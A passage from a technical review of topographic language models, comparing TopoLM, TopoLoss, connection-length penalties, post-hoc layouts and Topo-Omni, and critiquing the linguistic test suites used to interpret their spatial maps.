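Every layer adds the output of unit 17, for example, to the same place in the residual stream, which makes copying between layers easy. If units also had the same sheet positions in every layer, one layer could write a smooth pattern to the stream and the next could write a scaled copy of it. The copy would be just as smooth, so the second layer would have a low spatial loss without developing any organisation of its own. When positions are shuffled separately for each layer, the copied values are scattered across the next layer's sheet and the loss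 stays high.

Rathi and colleagues trained an otherwise equivalent model without the shuffle and tested it on nouns and verbs. The same spatial pattern appeared throughout the network. This repetition was only an easy way to satisfy the penalty, but someone looking at the maps alone could have concluded that the model had stable noun and verb areas at every stage of processing.

An argument that Rathi and colleagues do not make suggests that a model can produce a smooth map without changing what it computes. The residual stream can be rotated freely, which mixes the units without affecting the output. A layer's activity usually varies much more along some directions than others, and a suitable rotation can spread those dominant directions over the grid as broad, smooth patterns. Neighbouring units then respond alike, although the model computes exactly what it did before. If all sheets share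 one arrangement, a single rotation can smooth every layer that writes along the same dominant directions. When each sheet is shuffled separately, a rotation that smooths one will generally leave the others scattered, so the layers have to learn separate patterns. The argument still holds for a single sheet, so a smooth map by itself is no evidence that the model processes language differently from its control.

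### What the penalty costs

| Measure | TopoLM | Control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Next-word loss on held-out text (lower is better) | 3.075 | 2.966 |
| The same, as perplexity | 21.7 | 19.4 |
| BLiMP (higher is better) | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| GLUE (higher is better) | 0.68 | 0.65 |

Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. A model with a perplexity of 20 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. TopoLM's perplexity is about 12% higher than the control's.

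BLiMP tests whether a model prefers the acceptable sentence in a minimal pair, without any fine-tuning. TopoLM scored lower than the control on every subtask. Guessing would score 0.5, so the five-point drop in the average score removes about a fifth of the control's margin over chance. This matters when interpreting the maps, because a model can't organise a grammatical distinction it hasn't learned. The drop may be largest for rare constructions, since knowing them helps little with predicting ordinary text, but the average score can't confirm that.

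On GLUE, TopoLM did better than its control on most subtasks, and by three points on average. Rathi and colleagues kept the spatial loss on during fine-tuning, and they suggest that it acts as regularisation by limiting how independently the units can behave, which makes the model less likely to memorise the peculiarities of a small training set. That would fit the lower dimensionality in the vision models, though nobody has shown that it explains this result. The Topoformer scored 1.6 points lower on GLUE than its own control, so spatial constraints don't reliably help on these tasks.

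Rathi and colleagues conclude that the spatial organisation comes "at virtually no cost". The GLUE score supports them, but the model got clearly worse at next-word prediction, the task it was trained on, and at grammatical judgement. They report a single run of each model, so chance may account for part of every difference. Results from vision models make it harder to attribute the declines to chance alone. Margalit and colleagues trained five networks with the spatial loss and five without it, and median accuracy at naming objects was 43.9% with the loss and 48.5% without. Every network trained without the loss did better than every network trained with it. It seems most likely that the spatial loss caused a modest but real drop in TopoLM's performance too.

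### How the assumptions differ from local connectivity

| | Topoformer | TopoLM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What produces the map | Local pooling and local connections within attention | A penalty in the training objective |
| Connections removed | Distant ones in the attention output matrix | None |
| Attention heads per layer | 1 | 16 |
| What has positions | Queries, keys, values and attention outputs | Attention outputs and feed-forward outputs |
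| Number of sheets | 64 | 24 |

TopoLM applies its penalty to the attention output after the model has combined the heads. It can therefore use many heads without arranging their internal maps relative to one another. After training, it works as an ordinary transformer with a list of coordinates for its units.

The two models also rest on different assumptions about the brain. The Topoformer imposes short connections, which lead neighbouring units to become similar. TopoLM instead imposes similarity between neighbours as a stand-in for short connections, while still allowing every unit in a layer to take input from units anywhere. Rathi and colleagues rely on the TDANN for evidence that smoothness shortens wiring. Margalit and colleagues estimated the length of the fibres needed to link active patches in adjacent layers of that model, and found that stronger spatial weights made the fibres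 shorter but also made the network worse at recognising objects. It is unclear whether this carries over to TopoLM, because its unit positions are shuffled independently in every layer.

Both language models have several unconnected maps. Rathi and colleagues list this as a limitation because the cortex is a continuous sheet, and a simulated electric current applied to one of TopoLM's maps cannot spread to the next. AlKhamissi and colleagues later laid out all the layers of Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, a pretrained model that handles text, images and sound, on one large sheet. They then fine-tuned it with the same kind of spatial loss, sampling 100 neighbourhoods at each step, some of which cross the borders between parts of the model. If the units keep the same order in every layer of such a sheet, a pattern that repeats from layer to layer could again produce a fairly low loss, which TopoLM's shuffle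 was meant to prevent.

Their model, Topo-Omni, answered 43.8% of the questions on a multimodal test correctly, compared with 43.7% for a version fine-tuned without the spatial loss, and they report no measurable drop in performance. This is encouraging for anyone who wants a map of a capable model, but Topo-Omni had an easier task than TopoLM, which had to learn language and the map together from random weights. Topo-Omni was fine-tuned on only 4,364 videos, with target answers from the original model, so the procedure was designed to preserve abilities the model already had.

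## Smoothing the weights, and laying out a model that is already trained

TopoLM's penalty compares the activity of neighbouring units, so computing it requires running text through the model. Deb and colleagues instead used a penalty, TopoLoss, that depends only on a layer's weights. They call the models trained with it TopoNets.

### How TopoLoss works

Each output unit of a layer has one weight for every input. Deb and colleagues arrange the output units in a rectangle as close to square as their number allows. For a feed-forward layer that expands 768 numbers to 3,072, as in GPT-2 small, the rectangle is 48 by 64. The weights from one input to all 3,072 units then form a picture on the rectangle, called a slice, and the layer has 768 slices.

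At each training step, the method shrinks every slice by a factor of 3 in both directions and enlarges it again. This blurring removes detail that changes from one position to the next. If $C_i$ is a slice, $C'_i$ its blurred copy and $N$ the number of slices, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{topo}}=-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{C_i\cdot C'_i}{\lVert C_i\rVert\,\lVert C'_i\rVert}.$$

The fraction is the cosine similarity between the slice and its copy, which is 1 when they have the same pattern. Training minimises the task loss plus $\tau\mathcal{L}_{\text{topo}}$, where $\tau$ sets the strength of the spatial term.

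For example, suppose a slice has four positions in a row, and the blur averages the first two weights and the last two. The weights 3, 1, −1, −3 become 2, 2, −2, −2, and the similarity between the original and blurred weights is $16/(\sqrt{20}\sqrt{16})\approx0.89$. If the same weights are in the order 3, −1, 1, −3, they become 1, 1, −1, −1, and the similarity drops to 0.45.

Blurring does not change a slice whose weights are all equal, so such a slice gets a perfect score. A layer of identical units would therefore satisfy TopoLoss completely, whereas TopoLM's relative penalty does not reward similarity that is the same at every distance. Only the task loss opposes this collapse, and Deb and colleagues warn that topography may become too rigid for useful learning if $\tau$ is too high.

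One advantage of working on weights is that two units with nearly equal incoming weights compute nearly equal weighted sums for any input, apart from a constant difference in their biases, whether the construction is rare or common. Unlike TopoLM's penalty, TopoLoss does not depend on how often an input occurs, so it may also put more pressure on units that specialise in something rare.

### Why the first feed-forward matrix

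Deb and colleagues apply TopoLoss to the first matrix of every feed-forward layer in their language models, relying on earlier research that treats these layers as memories. Each hidden unit's incoming weights act as a key that matches a pattern in the input, and its outgoing weights determine what the unit adds to the residual stream when the pattern occurs. On this view, the first matrix holds lasting knowledge, while attention patterns change with every sentence.

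The structure of the transformer provides another reason, which they do not discuss. TopoLM's sheets hold outputs that go into the residual stream, where a rotation can produce a smooth map without changing what the model computes. A sheet of hidden units can't be smoothed this way, because the activation function acts on each unit separately. The units can be reordered freely, but mixing them changes what the layer computes.

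### The cost in grammatical judgement

Deb and colleagues trained a baseline GPT-Neo-125M and four versions with $\tau$ set to 1, 5, 10 and 50, all on Wikipedia. They also trained NanoGPT, a compact implementation of GPT-2 with about the same number of parameters, on 10 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu. For this model they trained a baseline and three versions with $\tau$ set to 0.5, 1 and 50.

They plot the BLiMP scores but don't list them, so small differences are hard to judge. They describe the GPT-Neo TopoNets as comparable to the GPT-Neo baseline, and the NanoGPT TopoNets as close to the NanoGPT baseline. Accuracy generally fell a little as $\tau$ rose. The gap did not seem to widen as training grew from 1 billion to 10 billion tokens, which is mildly encouraging for larger models.

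The NanoGPT versions are the closest comparison to TopoLM, which used the same text collection and lost five points on BLiMP. But TopoLoss constrains one matrix in each block and leaves attention alone, while TopoLM constrains the output of every attention and feed-forward layer. In image networks trained with TopoLoss, the reported drop in ResNet-18's accuracy was 3% with topography in 8 places and 7% with topography in all 19 targeted convolutional layers. TopoLoss may therefore seem to reduce language performance less than TopoLM partly because it constrains less of the model.

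The smoothness score measures the degree of topography. It is the difference between the highest and lowest values on a plot of the correlation between units' activity against the distance between them. Because the score is based on activity, it tests whether similar weights produce similar responses. It doesn't measure how quickly the correlation falls with distance, so a single broad gradient could score as well as many small patches.

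### Fewer independent patterns

TopoLoss also changes how many independent patterns a layer's activity contains. Deb and colleagues measure this with effective dimensionality,

$$D=\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2},$$

where the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of the activity's covariance matrix, that is, the amounts of variation along its principal components. Four equal eigenvalues of 4 give $256/64=4$ dimensions. With eigenvalues of 13, 1, 1 and 1, the total variation is the same but $D$ is only about 1.5, because one pattern dominates.

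Across their language models, smoother sheets had fewer effective dimensions, with a correlation of −0.96. The correlation between BLiMP accuracy and dimensionality was 0.37, which was not significant. They conclude that the reduction comes from topography rather than from poorer performance. The two correlations differed significantly, but with only nine language models, including the baselines, they could easily have missed a moderate relation between performance and dimensionality.

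The relation to smoothness is also partly arithmetic. If a layer has $n$ units with equal variance, the formula simplifies to

$$D=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\,\overline{r^2}},$$

where $\overline{r^2}$ is the average squared correlation between two different units. With 3,072 units, an average of 0.01 gives about 97 dimensions, and an average of 0.05 gives about 20. Making neighbours respond alike raises this average unless other pairs become less alike.

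A weak constraint does not always lower effective dimensionality. On web text, it was higher in the GPT-Neo version with $\tau=1$ than in its baseline, and began to decline only at $\tau=5$.

Where a TopoNet has lower effective dimensionality than its baseline, the constraint must have changed the representation, not merely reordered the units. Effective dimensionality depends on the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, which stay the same when the units are reordered or the activity is rotated. Reordering only permutes the matrix's rows and columns together.

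The blur limits how varied the units can be. If every slice exactly matched its blurred copy, each slice would have about 340 free values, roughly one for each three-by-three block, instead of 3,072. The layer's weighted sums could then contain at most about 340 independent patterns, compared with 768 in an unconstrained layer.

A patch of 50 similar units in a TopoNet may carry no more information than a handful of scattered units in its baseline, so the area of a patch on the map is a poor measure of how much the model represents about a category.

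### Pruning and compressing the sheet

Redundant units should be easier to remove, and Deb and colleagues tested this in two ways. They first set up to 80% of the weights to zero, starting with the smallest. The GPT-Neo and image TopoNets lost less performance than their baselines. Deb and colleagues take this as a sign of sparser weights, meaning that more of them were already close to zero. Redundancy could produce the same result, since damage to one unit matters less when its neighbours respond almost identically.

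The second test shrank the sheets so that each small neighbourhood shared one set of incoming weights. Removing 80% of the weights in the first feed-forward matrices cut GPT-Neo from 125.6 million parameters to 102.3 million. This is a reduction of only 19% because those matrices hold less than a quarter of the model's parameters. Performance held up best in the models with the strongest topography. The NanoGPT version with $\tau=50$ also did much better in this test than the baseline and the versions with weaker topography.

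This second result is close to a check that training worked. TopoLoss had already rewarded weights that keep their pattern after shrinking by a factor of 3, and keeping a fifth of the weights shrinks each side of the sheet by a factor of only about 2.2. The result is still useful for compression, but it does not show that the remaining patches correspond to anything linguistic.

### Penalising long connections

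Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, put the cost on the connections between layers. In their basic version of brain-inspired modular training, the units of each layer stand in a row, and the rows are stacked one above another. If $w_{jk}$ is the weight between two units and $d_{jk}$ the distance between them, training minimises

$$\ell=\ell_{\text{task}}+\lambda\sum_{j,k}d_{jk}\lvert w_{jk}\rvert,$$

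plus a similar term for biases. The penalty drives unhelpful weights towards zero, and it acts most strongly on long connections.

Units may also swap places. Suppose a unit's only strong connection has a weight of 2 and runs to a target five steps away, giving a penalty of 10. If the unit were one step away, the penalty would be 2. Ordinary training changes weights but not positions, so it would have to strengthen a replacement near the target while weakening the original, and predictions might get worse along the way. In a swap, each unit keeps its weights, so the network's output stays the same. Every 200 training steps, the algorithm picks the units with the largest total weights and swaps each with whichever unit in its layer reduces the penalty most, if any swap would reduce it.

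The result is a wiring diagram rather than a topographic map in the usual sense, because the penalty does not require neighbouring units to respond alike. On small problems, the diagrams are easy to read. When Liu and colleagues trained a network on two formulas with no inputs in common, it split into two parts. A network that learned addition modulo 59 developed three modules. Removing any one of them reduced accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%, so the network seems to combine their outputs, somewhat like votes.

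They report "no or modest performance drop", which seems fair for classifying handwritten digits, where accuracy fell from 98.5% to 98.0%. But on one formula, the error rose almost elevenfold, from 0.00012 to 0.0013, though it remained small.

The largest language-like test used a tiny transformer with two layers, one attention head and vectors of 32 numbers, which learned to infer the slope of a line from one example. The diagram made the active units easy to find but did not explain what they represented. No single unit contained the slope, which was encoded nonlinearly by pairs of units.

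The diagrams can also vary between runs. In the addition task, adding noise of about one part in a million to the starting weights noticeably changed the later connections, although the modules mostly stayed in the same positions. The authors conjecture that training passes through many branching points. *Growing Brains* (2023) extended the method to recurrent networks trained on 20 tasks, with the hidden units on a two-dimensional grid. These networks are still far from language models.

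An outside test gives some idea of how useful this is. In *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani (2024) trained digit classifiers in five ways and automatically searched each for a circuit, a small group of units that does a particular job. The table shows how much the circuit's output differed from the full network's (lower is better) and what share of connections the circuit left out.

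| Training | Gap, detecting circles | Gap, detecting straight lines | Connections left out, circles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 8.94 | 7.12 | 86.4% |
| Sparsity penalty only | 2.34 | 1.38 | 95.5% |
| Length penalty and swaps | 1.27 | 1.33 | 98.6% |

Nainani concludes that the method significantly improves circuit discovery. But most of the improvement over ordinary training comes from the sparsity penalty, which needs no positions. The spatial method adds a clear gain for circles but almost none for straight lines, where the difference is well within the reported uncertainty. The search was less than 3% faster than in the ordinary network. Training with swaps used almost 1.5 times as much memory and took considerably longer. Nainani also suggests that reducing the number of active units might make each one respond to more unrelated things.

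### Sorting what a trained model already has

All the methods so far change the model during training. Researchers can instead record a finished model's activity and sort its units afterwards. A self-organising map can do this by treating each unit's list of responses as an input, so that units with similar lists land on nearby grid positions. Sorting the units this way leaves the representation unchanged, which Deb and colleagues count as a disadvantage because the model does not become more compact. For someone who wants to understand an existing model, this is an advantage, because the patches can only reflect similarities that the model already had, and its performance cannot suffer.

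A layout made after training is less orderly than one produced by training for topography. A position on a square grid has at most eight immediate neighbours, so if a unit closely resembles 50 others, most of them must be further away. A unit that resembles two unrelated groups may end up next to only one. Activity that varies in 20 independent ways cannot be mapped onto a two-dimensional sheet without breaks. Training for topography eases the problem partly by reducing the number of independent patterns, which a layout made afterwards cannot do.

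Another approach gives positions to features instead of units. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to express a layer's activity as a sum of a few features from a large set. Each feature is a direction in the space of that layer's activity. A projection method such as UMAP, which is designed to keep neighbours together, then turns these directions into points on a scatter plot.

This works better than sorting the units when units respond to several unrelated things, because one unit can contribute to many features. But the features depend on the autoencoder's size and training, and the autoencoder usually misses some of the activity. The plot is also reliable mainly over short distances. Two clusters on opposite sides may be at least as similar as two separated by a small gap, so the overall shape deserves little weight.

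### Topo-Omni: adding a sheet to a trained model

Topo-Omni (June 2026) falls between the two approaches. AlKhamissi and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, which has 32 vision layers, 32 audio layers and 36 layers that process language and combine the inputs. After each layer, they inserted a trainable square matrix $W_l$ that maps the layer's activity $x$ onto the sheet as $W_lx$. The pseudo-inverse $W_l^+$, which undoes $W_l$ as far as possible, then converts the result back before the next layer.

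Each $W_l$ starts as the identity matrix plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.001, so the sheet begins as an almost exact copy of the model's activity. The layers of each component form a continuous strip. The vision and audio strips lie side by side, with the language strip above them. For the spatial loss, AlKhamissi and colleagues average activity over two-second windows to match the timing of brain scans.

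Fine-tuning combines the spatial loss, weighted by 20, with self-distillation, which trains the altered model to reproduce the original model's video captions. The clusters on the finished sheet include one for language.

The design makes it possible to obtain a smooth sheet without changing the model's behaviour at all. If $W_l$ has an inverse, then $W_l^+W_lx=x$, and the next layer receives exactly what it would have received without the sheet. Let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix of the layer's activity and $T$ any covariance we would like to see on the sheet, such as one in which similarity falls steadily with distance. If both matrices are invertible, we can choose

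$$W_l=T^{1/2}\Sigma^{-1/2},\qquad\text{so that}\qquad W_l\Sigma W_l^{\top}=T.$$

The projection alone can therefore give any single layer a smooth map, whatever the layer represents. AlKhamissi and colleagues do not discuss this possibility. Their fine-tuned model may not have become smooth this way, since $W_l$ starts near the identity and the spatial loss also compares neighbouring layers. But because the projection could produce the smoothness, a smooth sheet with undiminished task scores is weak evidence that the underlying model became spatially organised. Each unit on the sheet is also a mixture of the model's original units, so a patch corresponds to a group of directions in the model's activity rather than a group of original units.

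AlKhamissi and colleagues tested Topo-Omni on OmniBench, whose questions combine images, sound and text. They compared it with the original model and with a version fine-tuned on the same captions without the spatial loss.

| OmniBench accuracy (%) | Topo-Omni | Fine-tuned without spatial loss | Original model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overall | 43.78 | 43.70 | 43.35 |
| Music | 52.83 | 53.77 | 52.83 |
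| Speech | 43.58 | 43.84 | 43.06 |
| Sound events | 40.75 | 39.25 | 40.38 |

No difference between Topo-Omni and either baseline was statistically significant. The overall percentages are consistent with 500, 499 and 495 correct answers out of 1,142, so the spatial loss accounts for a net difference of one question. The largest gap between the two fine-tuned versions, on sound events, is about four questions.

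However, OmniBench does not directly measure grammatical judgement or next-word prediction, where TopoLM performed worse. AlKhamissi and colleagues leave open what effect the spatial loss would have with much more training data, or in a model trained from scratch.

### The methods compared

| Method | What it constrains or sorts | Does the model change? | Largest model tried | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
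| Topoformer | Connections within attention | Yes, from the start of training | 16-layer BERT-style model | 1.6 points on GLUE; one attention head per layer |
| TopoLM | Similarity of activity in attention and feed-forward outputs | Yes, from the start of training | About the size of GPT-2 small | 12% higher perplexity; 5 points on BLiMP; 3-point gain on GLUE |
| TopoLoss | Smoothness of the first feed-forward matrix | Yes, from the start of training | About 125 million parameters for language | Small drop on BLiMP; fewer independent patterns at higher strengths |
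| Connection-length penalty with swaps | Length and strength of connections | Yes, though the swaps alone change nothing | Two-layer transformer with vectors of 32 numbers | Higher error on some toy tasks; almost 1.5 times the training memory |
| Self-organising map | Existing units or representations | No | Depends on the activity recorded, not on retraining | No loss of performance; a less orderly map |
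| Plot of sparse-autoencoder features | Directions found by a second network | No | Depends on the autoencoder, not on retraining | Training the autoencoder; unreliable long distances |
| Topo-Omni | Similarity of activity on one continuous sheet | Yes, through added projections and fine-tuning | Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | Extra matrices and fine-tuning; no measurable loss on OmniBench |

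## Linguistic test suites and what each can show

The patches on a topographic model's sheets have no labels, so researchers find out what a patch responds to by running a test suite through the model and looking for units whose activity differs between the suite's two conditions. A unit's activity can differ for reasons unrelated to the property the suite is named after, so the design of the sentences limits what a map can show.

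### Two uses for the same sentences

*BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) gives the pair "The cats annoy Tim" and "The cats annoys Tim". In a behavioural test, the model passes if it assigns a higher probability to the acceptable sentence. In an internal contrast, researchers use many such pairs to look for units that respond differently to acceptable and unacceptable sentences.

Passing the behavioural test does not guarantee a clear internal contrast. In a left-to-right model such as TopoLM, the activity up to "cats" is identical in both sentences because the model has read the same words, and that activity determines how probable "annoy" and "annoys" are. Unit activity can differ only from the verb onwards, after the model has made its prediction. A model could therefore predict verbs well without having any units that respond to a violation afterwards. Conversely, some units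 will respond differently to "annoy" and "annoys" even in a model that has learned no grammar, because they are different words.

Hardy and Padó (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?*, used BLiMP to test both the sentence preferences and the internal features of six models. Each model gave a higher probability to the acceptable sentence in roughly 74% to 80% of pairs. Hardy and Padó then used sparse autoencoders to find features that were more active in unacceptable sentences, and switched off the strongest ones. If these features detected violations, removing them should make unacceptable sentences more probable, leave acceptable ones almost unchanged, and affect the unacceptable ones more. The results met all three conditions with statistical significance for only one of 13 grammatical phenomena, in one model (GPT-2). Removing the features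 often changed the probability of acceptable sentences too, which suggests that the features reflect general fluency. The autoencoders may have missed better features, so violation detectors could still exist.

### The eight Topoformer suites

Binhuraib and colleagues assembled eight suites for the Topoformer, each with 38 sentences per condition. They made the intactness suite by scrambling ordinary sentences. For three suites about meaning, they took words from earlier psychology and neuroscience research and had ChatGPT write a sentence of about ten words around each. The semantic acceptability suite uses conceptual minimal pairs, in which a property is true of one thing and false of another. The three grammatical suites come from SyntaxGym, an online platform for testing language models.

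| Suite | Example of one condition | Example of the other | Origin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intactness | She scored 2 goals in the soccer game. | Soccer scored game. the She in 2 goals. | Scrambling |
| Animacy | The gnu galloped across the savanna, majestic and swift. | The oven's warm glow promised delicious, freshly baked bread. | Word lists and ChatGPT |
| Concreteness | She peeled the banana slowly, savoring its sweet, ripe aroma. | Her motive for volunteering was purely altruistic and kind. | Word lists and ChatGPT |
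| Visual or motor meaning | To solve problems, I often visualize them in my mind. | His grip on the rope tightened as he climbed higher. | Word lists, word norms and ChatGPT |
| Semantic acceptability | A sunflower has yellow petals. | A peanut has yellow petals. | Conceptual minimal pairs |
| Agreement | The authors that hurt the senator are good. | The authors that hurt the senator is good. | SyntaxGym |
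| Reflexive licensing | The authors that liked the senator hurt themselves. | The authors that liked the senator hurt himself. | SyntaxGym |
| Garden path | As the criminal shot the woman … yelled … | As the criminal fled the woman … yelled … | SyntaxGym |

The intactness suite controls for vocabulary, since both conditions contain the same words. But scrambling destroys both grammar and meaning, and makes almost every word harder to predict. The words also keep their original capitals and punctuation, so a unit that responds to misplaced full stops, such as the one in the middle of the scrambled example, would count as selective for intactness.

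### Matched for surprisal, but not for topic

The animacy suite uses 38 animate and 38 inanimate words, drawn at random from lists of 120 each in a 2013 study by Konkle and Caramazza. The concreteness words come from lists of 50 concrete and 50 abstract words in a 2005 brain-imaging study by Binder and colleagues. For visual and motor meaning, Binhuraib and colleagues used all 23 verbs of each type from a 2010 study by Desai and colleagues. They added 15 words per condition from the Lancaster Sensorimotor Norms, ratings of how strongly about 40,000 English words relate to each sense and to actions with parts of the body.

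Binhuraib and colleagues checked that the two conditions in each of these suites did not differ significantly in surprisal (all three p-values were above 0.11). Surprisal is the negative logarithm of a token's probability, so a token with a probability of 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits. They used GPT-2 to get the probabilities and averaged surprisal over each sentence.

This check rules out large differences in predictability but not moderate ones. With 38 sentences per condition, a t-test would miss a true difference of half a standard deviation about four times in ten. GPT-2 predicts each word only from the words before it, while the Topoformer uses words on both sides, so sentences that are equally predictable for one model may not be for the other. Sentence length is only roughly matched, because the request was for about ten words.

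The larger problem is that the sentences differ in nearly every word. The gnu sentence is about running across grassland and the oven sentence is about baking. If ChatGPT tended to put animals outdoors and in motion, a unit that responds to landscapes or verbs of movement would look selective for animacy. The visual and motor examples also differ in concreteness, because one describes thinking and the other climbing a rope. These suites can show that a unit distinguishes two collections of sentences. To attribute the difference to animacy, researchers would need pairs such as "The gnu stood in the corner" and "The oven stood in the corner", in which only the noun changes.

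### Conceptual minimal pairs

The semantic acceptability suite comes closer to that design. Misra, Rayz and Ettinger (2022) built the 49,280 pairs in *COMPS* from 521 concepts and 3,645 properties, choosing the wrong concept for each pair in one of four ways. For a zebra's stripes, the wrong animal could be a horse (closest in a taxonomy), a deer (most shared properties), a giraffe (most similar patterns of word use) or a bat (random). The choice matters because the models they tested were up to 25 points less accurate when the two concepts were similar. Binhuraib and colleagues do not report how similar the concepts in their 38 pairs are.

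Misra and colleagues designed the pairs for a behavioural test that compares the probability of the same phrase, such as "can fly", after "A robin" and after "A penguin". The nouns affect the score only by changing the probability of that phrase. An average of a unit's activity over the whole sentence also includes its response to the noun itself, so a unit that responds to flowers would help separate the sunflower sentence from the peanut sentence. A suite could avoid this by using every noun in one true sentence and one false one, for instance by adding a true sentence about peanuts and a false one about sunflowers.

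### Grammatical suites away from their original use

Hu, Gauthier and colleagues (2020), in *A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models*, assembled 34 grammatical suites in the SyntaxGym format and sorted them into six groups. The Topoformer suites cover three of these groups (agreement, licensing and garden-path effects) and leave out the rest, including long-distance dependencies and nested clauses.

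Hu and colleagues measure surprisal at one critical place in the sentence, and most of their suites cross two factors. One example begins "The child kicked in the chaos found", and the measurement is the surprisal at "found". The other three versions replace "kicked" with "forgotten", insert "who was" after "child", or do both:

| | "kicked" | "forgotten" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Without "who was" | A | B |
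| With "who was" | C | D |

In A, readers tend to take "kicked" as the main verb, so "found" comes as a shock. "Forgotten" in B can't be read that way, and "who was" removes the ambiguity in C and D. If $S$ is the surprisal at "found", the garden-path effect is

$$(S_A-S_B)-(S_C-S_D).$$

Any general difference between "kicked" and "forgotten" affects both brackets equally and cancels out.

The Topoformer's garden-path test makes only one comparison, between sentences containing "shot" and sentences containing "fled". A unit that responds differently to those two verbs will therefore appear on the map even if its response has nothing to do with ambiguity. Adding versions with a comma after the verb, which removes the ambiguity, would provide the missing second comparison, between the same verbs in unambiguous sentences.

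Many of the suites are also poorly suited to the Topoformer because they rely on ambiguities that arise while reading word by word. Hu and colleagues tested only left-to-right models for this reason. The Topoformer receives the whole sentence at once, so every word can draw on "yelled" from the first layer. It is doubtful whether garden-path sentences can mislead such a model at all.

The agreement and reflexive suites transfer better, though they may not balance singular and plural subjects. In the agreement example, the acceptable sentence contains "are" and the unacceptable one contains "is". If all the subjects were plural, the contrast would only compare two common words. Including singular subjects ("The author that hurt the senators is good") would put both verb forms in both conditions. The suites Hu and colleagues describe typically have 20 to 30 items, so 38 sentences per condition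 probably include more than one version of each item, perhaps to provide this balance. The Topoformer paper gives only plural examples.

### How averaging dilutes a one-word difference

Binhuraib and colleagues average each unit's activity over all tokens in a sentence before comparing conditions. This works well for the animacy suite, where any word may contribute to the difference, but it makes the two sentences in a minimal pair harder to tell apart.

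Take ten-word sentences in which one word changes, and treat each word as one token. Suppose a unit's activity is 2 higher at the changed word in one condition and is the same on average at the other nine. Suppose also that activity at any single word varies from sentence to sentence with a standard deviation of 1.6, independently of the other words. With 38 sentences per condition, an ordinary unpaired t-test gives:

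| | At the changed word | Averaged over ten words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Difference between conditions | 2.0 | 0.20 |
| Standard deviation across sentences | 1.6 | 0.51 |
| Standard error of the difference | 0.37 | 0.12 |
| t | 5.4 | 1.7 |

Averaging divides the difference by 10 but the random variation by only $\sqrt{10}$, so t falls by a factor of about 3.2. Even a strong response can then fall below the value of about 2.0 needed for significance at the usual 5% level. If activity at different words rises and falls together, averaging removes less of the variation and t falls further.

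Real models may lose less than this, because attention can carry the effect of the changed word to other words. The effect can reach every position in the sentence in the Topoformer, but only later positions in a left-to-right model. In the agreement example, the changed verb is the seventh of eight words, so only one word comes after it.

A paired t-test would also help, because it compares each sentence with its own partner and so largely cancels the effect of the unchanged words. Dividing all the remaining differences by ten doesn't change t. Binhuraib and colleagues mention using a two-tailed t-test for their maps but don't say whether they paired the sentences.

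In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) recorded activity only at the last token instead of averaging. By that token, a left-to-right model has processed the entire sentence. This method avoids dilution but misses any response that fades before the sentence ends.

Dilution makes the suites hard to compare. If a model's grammatical map is weak and its animacy map is strong, the model may organise meaning more clearly than grammar, or the difference may arise only because the grammatical suite changes a single word while the animacy suite changes nearly all of them.

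### Grammar or surprise?

A model that has learned agreement gives "are" a higher probability than "is" after "The authors that hurt the senator", so "is" is both ungrammatical and unexpected. A unit that responds to any unexpected word would therefore look like a detector of agreement errors. Matching the grammatical and ungrammatical versions on surprisal can't solve this, because a model that has learned the rule will always assign higher surprisal to the violation.

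The example does partly control for the simplest kind of surprise, an unlikely pair of neighbouring words. The noun just before the verb is "senator", so a model that uses only neighbouring words would rate the correct "senator are" as less likely than the incorrect "senator is". A unit that tracks unusual word pairs would therefore respond more strongly to the acceptable sentence.

The best control for surprise in general is a sentence that is grammatical but odd. Kryvosheieva and colleagues made such sentences by replacing nouns or verbs in acceptable BLiMP sentences with words of similar length and frequency, and checked by hand that the sentences were still grammatical. In each of seven models, they had already found the 1% of units that best separated acceptable from unacceptable sentences for each grammatical phenomenon. They did the same for the odd sentences and measured how many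 of the resulting units were also among those found for the grammatical phenomena.

| Units for one type of agreement, compared with units for | Average overlap |
| --- | --- |
| Other types of agreement | 15% to 23% |
| Odd but grammatical word choices | 13% |
| Violations other than agreement | 6% to 8% |

Kryvosheieva and colleagues conclude that the agreement units mainly capture grammar, but the figures support this only moderately. The agreement units had more in common with the units for odd word choices than with those for other grammatical errors, so many of them may respond to unexpected words of any kind. None of the Topoformer's grammatical suites includes odd word choices as a control.

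### The language localizer

Rathi and colleagues tested TopoLM with materials from brain research, which makes its maps easier to compare with scans. One set, the language localizer, consists of 160 sentences and 160 strings of non-words, each 12 words long. Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues used it in 2010 to find the language areas of individual people. The contrast is deliberately broad, because the sentences have familiar words, grammar and meaning that the strings of non-words lack.

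In people, the non-words control for the effort of seeing and reading letters. A language model receives tokens instead of letters, and its tokenizer splits unfamiliar strings into pieces. Twelve non-words therefore usually produce more tokens than twelve ordinary words, and many of those tokens are fragments. A unit that responds to whole words rather than fragments would count as language-selective.

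Rathi and colleagues followed the localizer with a separate set of materials that separates words from structure:

| | Real words | Non-words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sentence structure | Ordinary sentences | "Jabberwocky" sentences, with non-words in place of the content words |
| No structure | Scrambled words | Scrambled non-words |

A unit that responds only to familiar words should respond similarly to ordinary sentences and scrambled words. Using new materials for this step also avoids circularity, since units chosen for their response to one set of sentences will tend to repeat that response on the same set.

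### Nouns and verbs

The noun and verb materials come from two brain-imaging studies, by Elli and colleagues (2019) and Hauptman and colleagues (2024). Participants heard two words and judged how similar they were. Each of the 288 noun pairs and 288 verb pairs used words from a single subcategory, such as birds or mammals for nouns, or light or sound for verbs.

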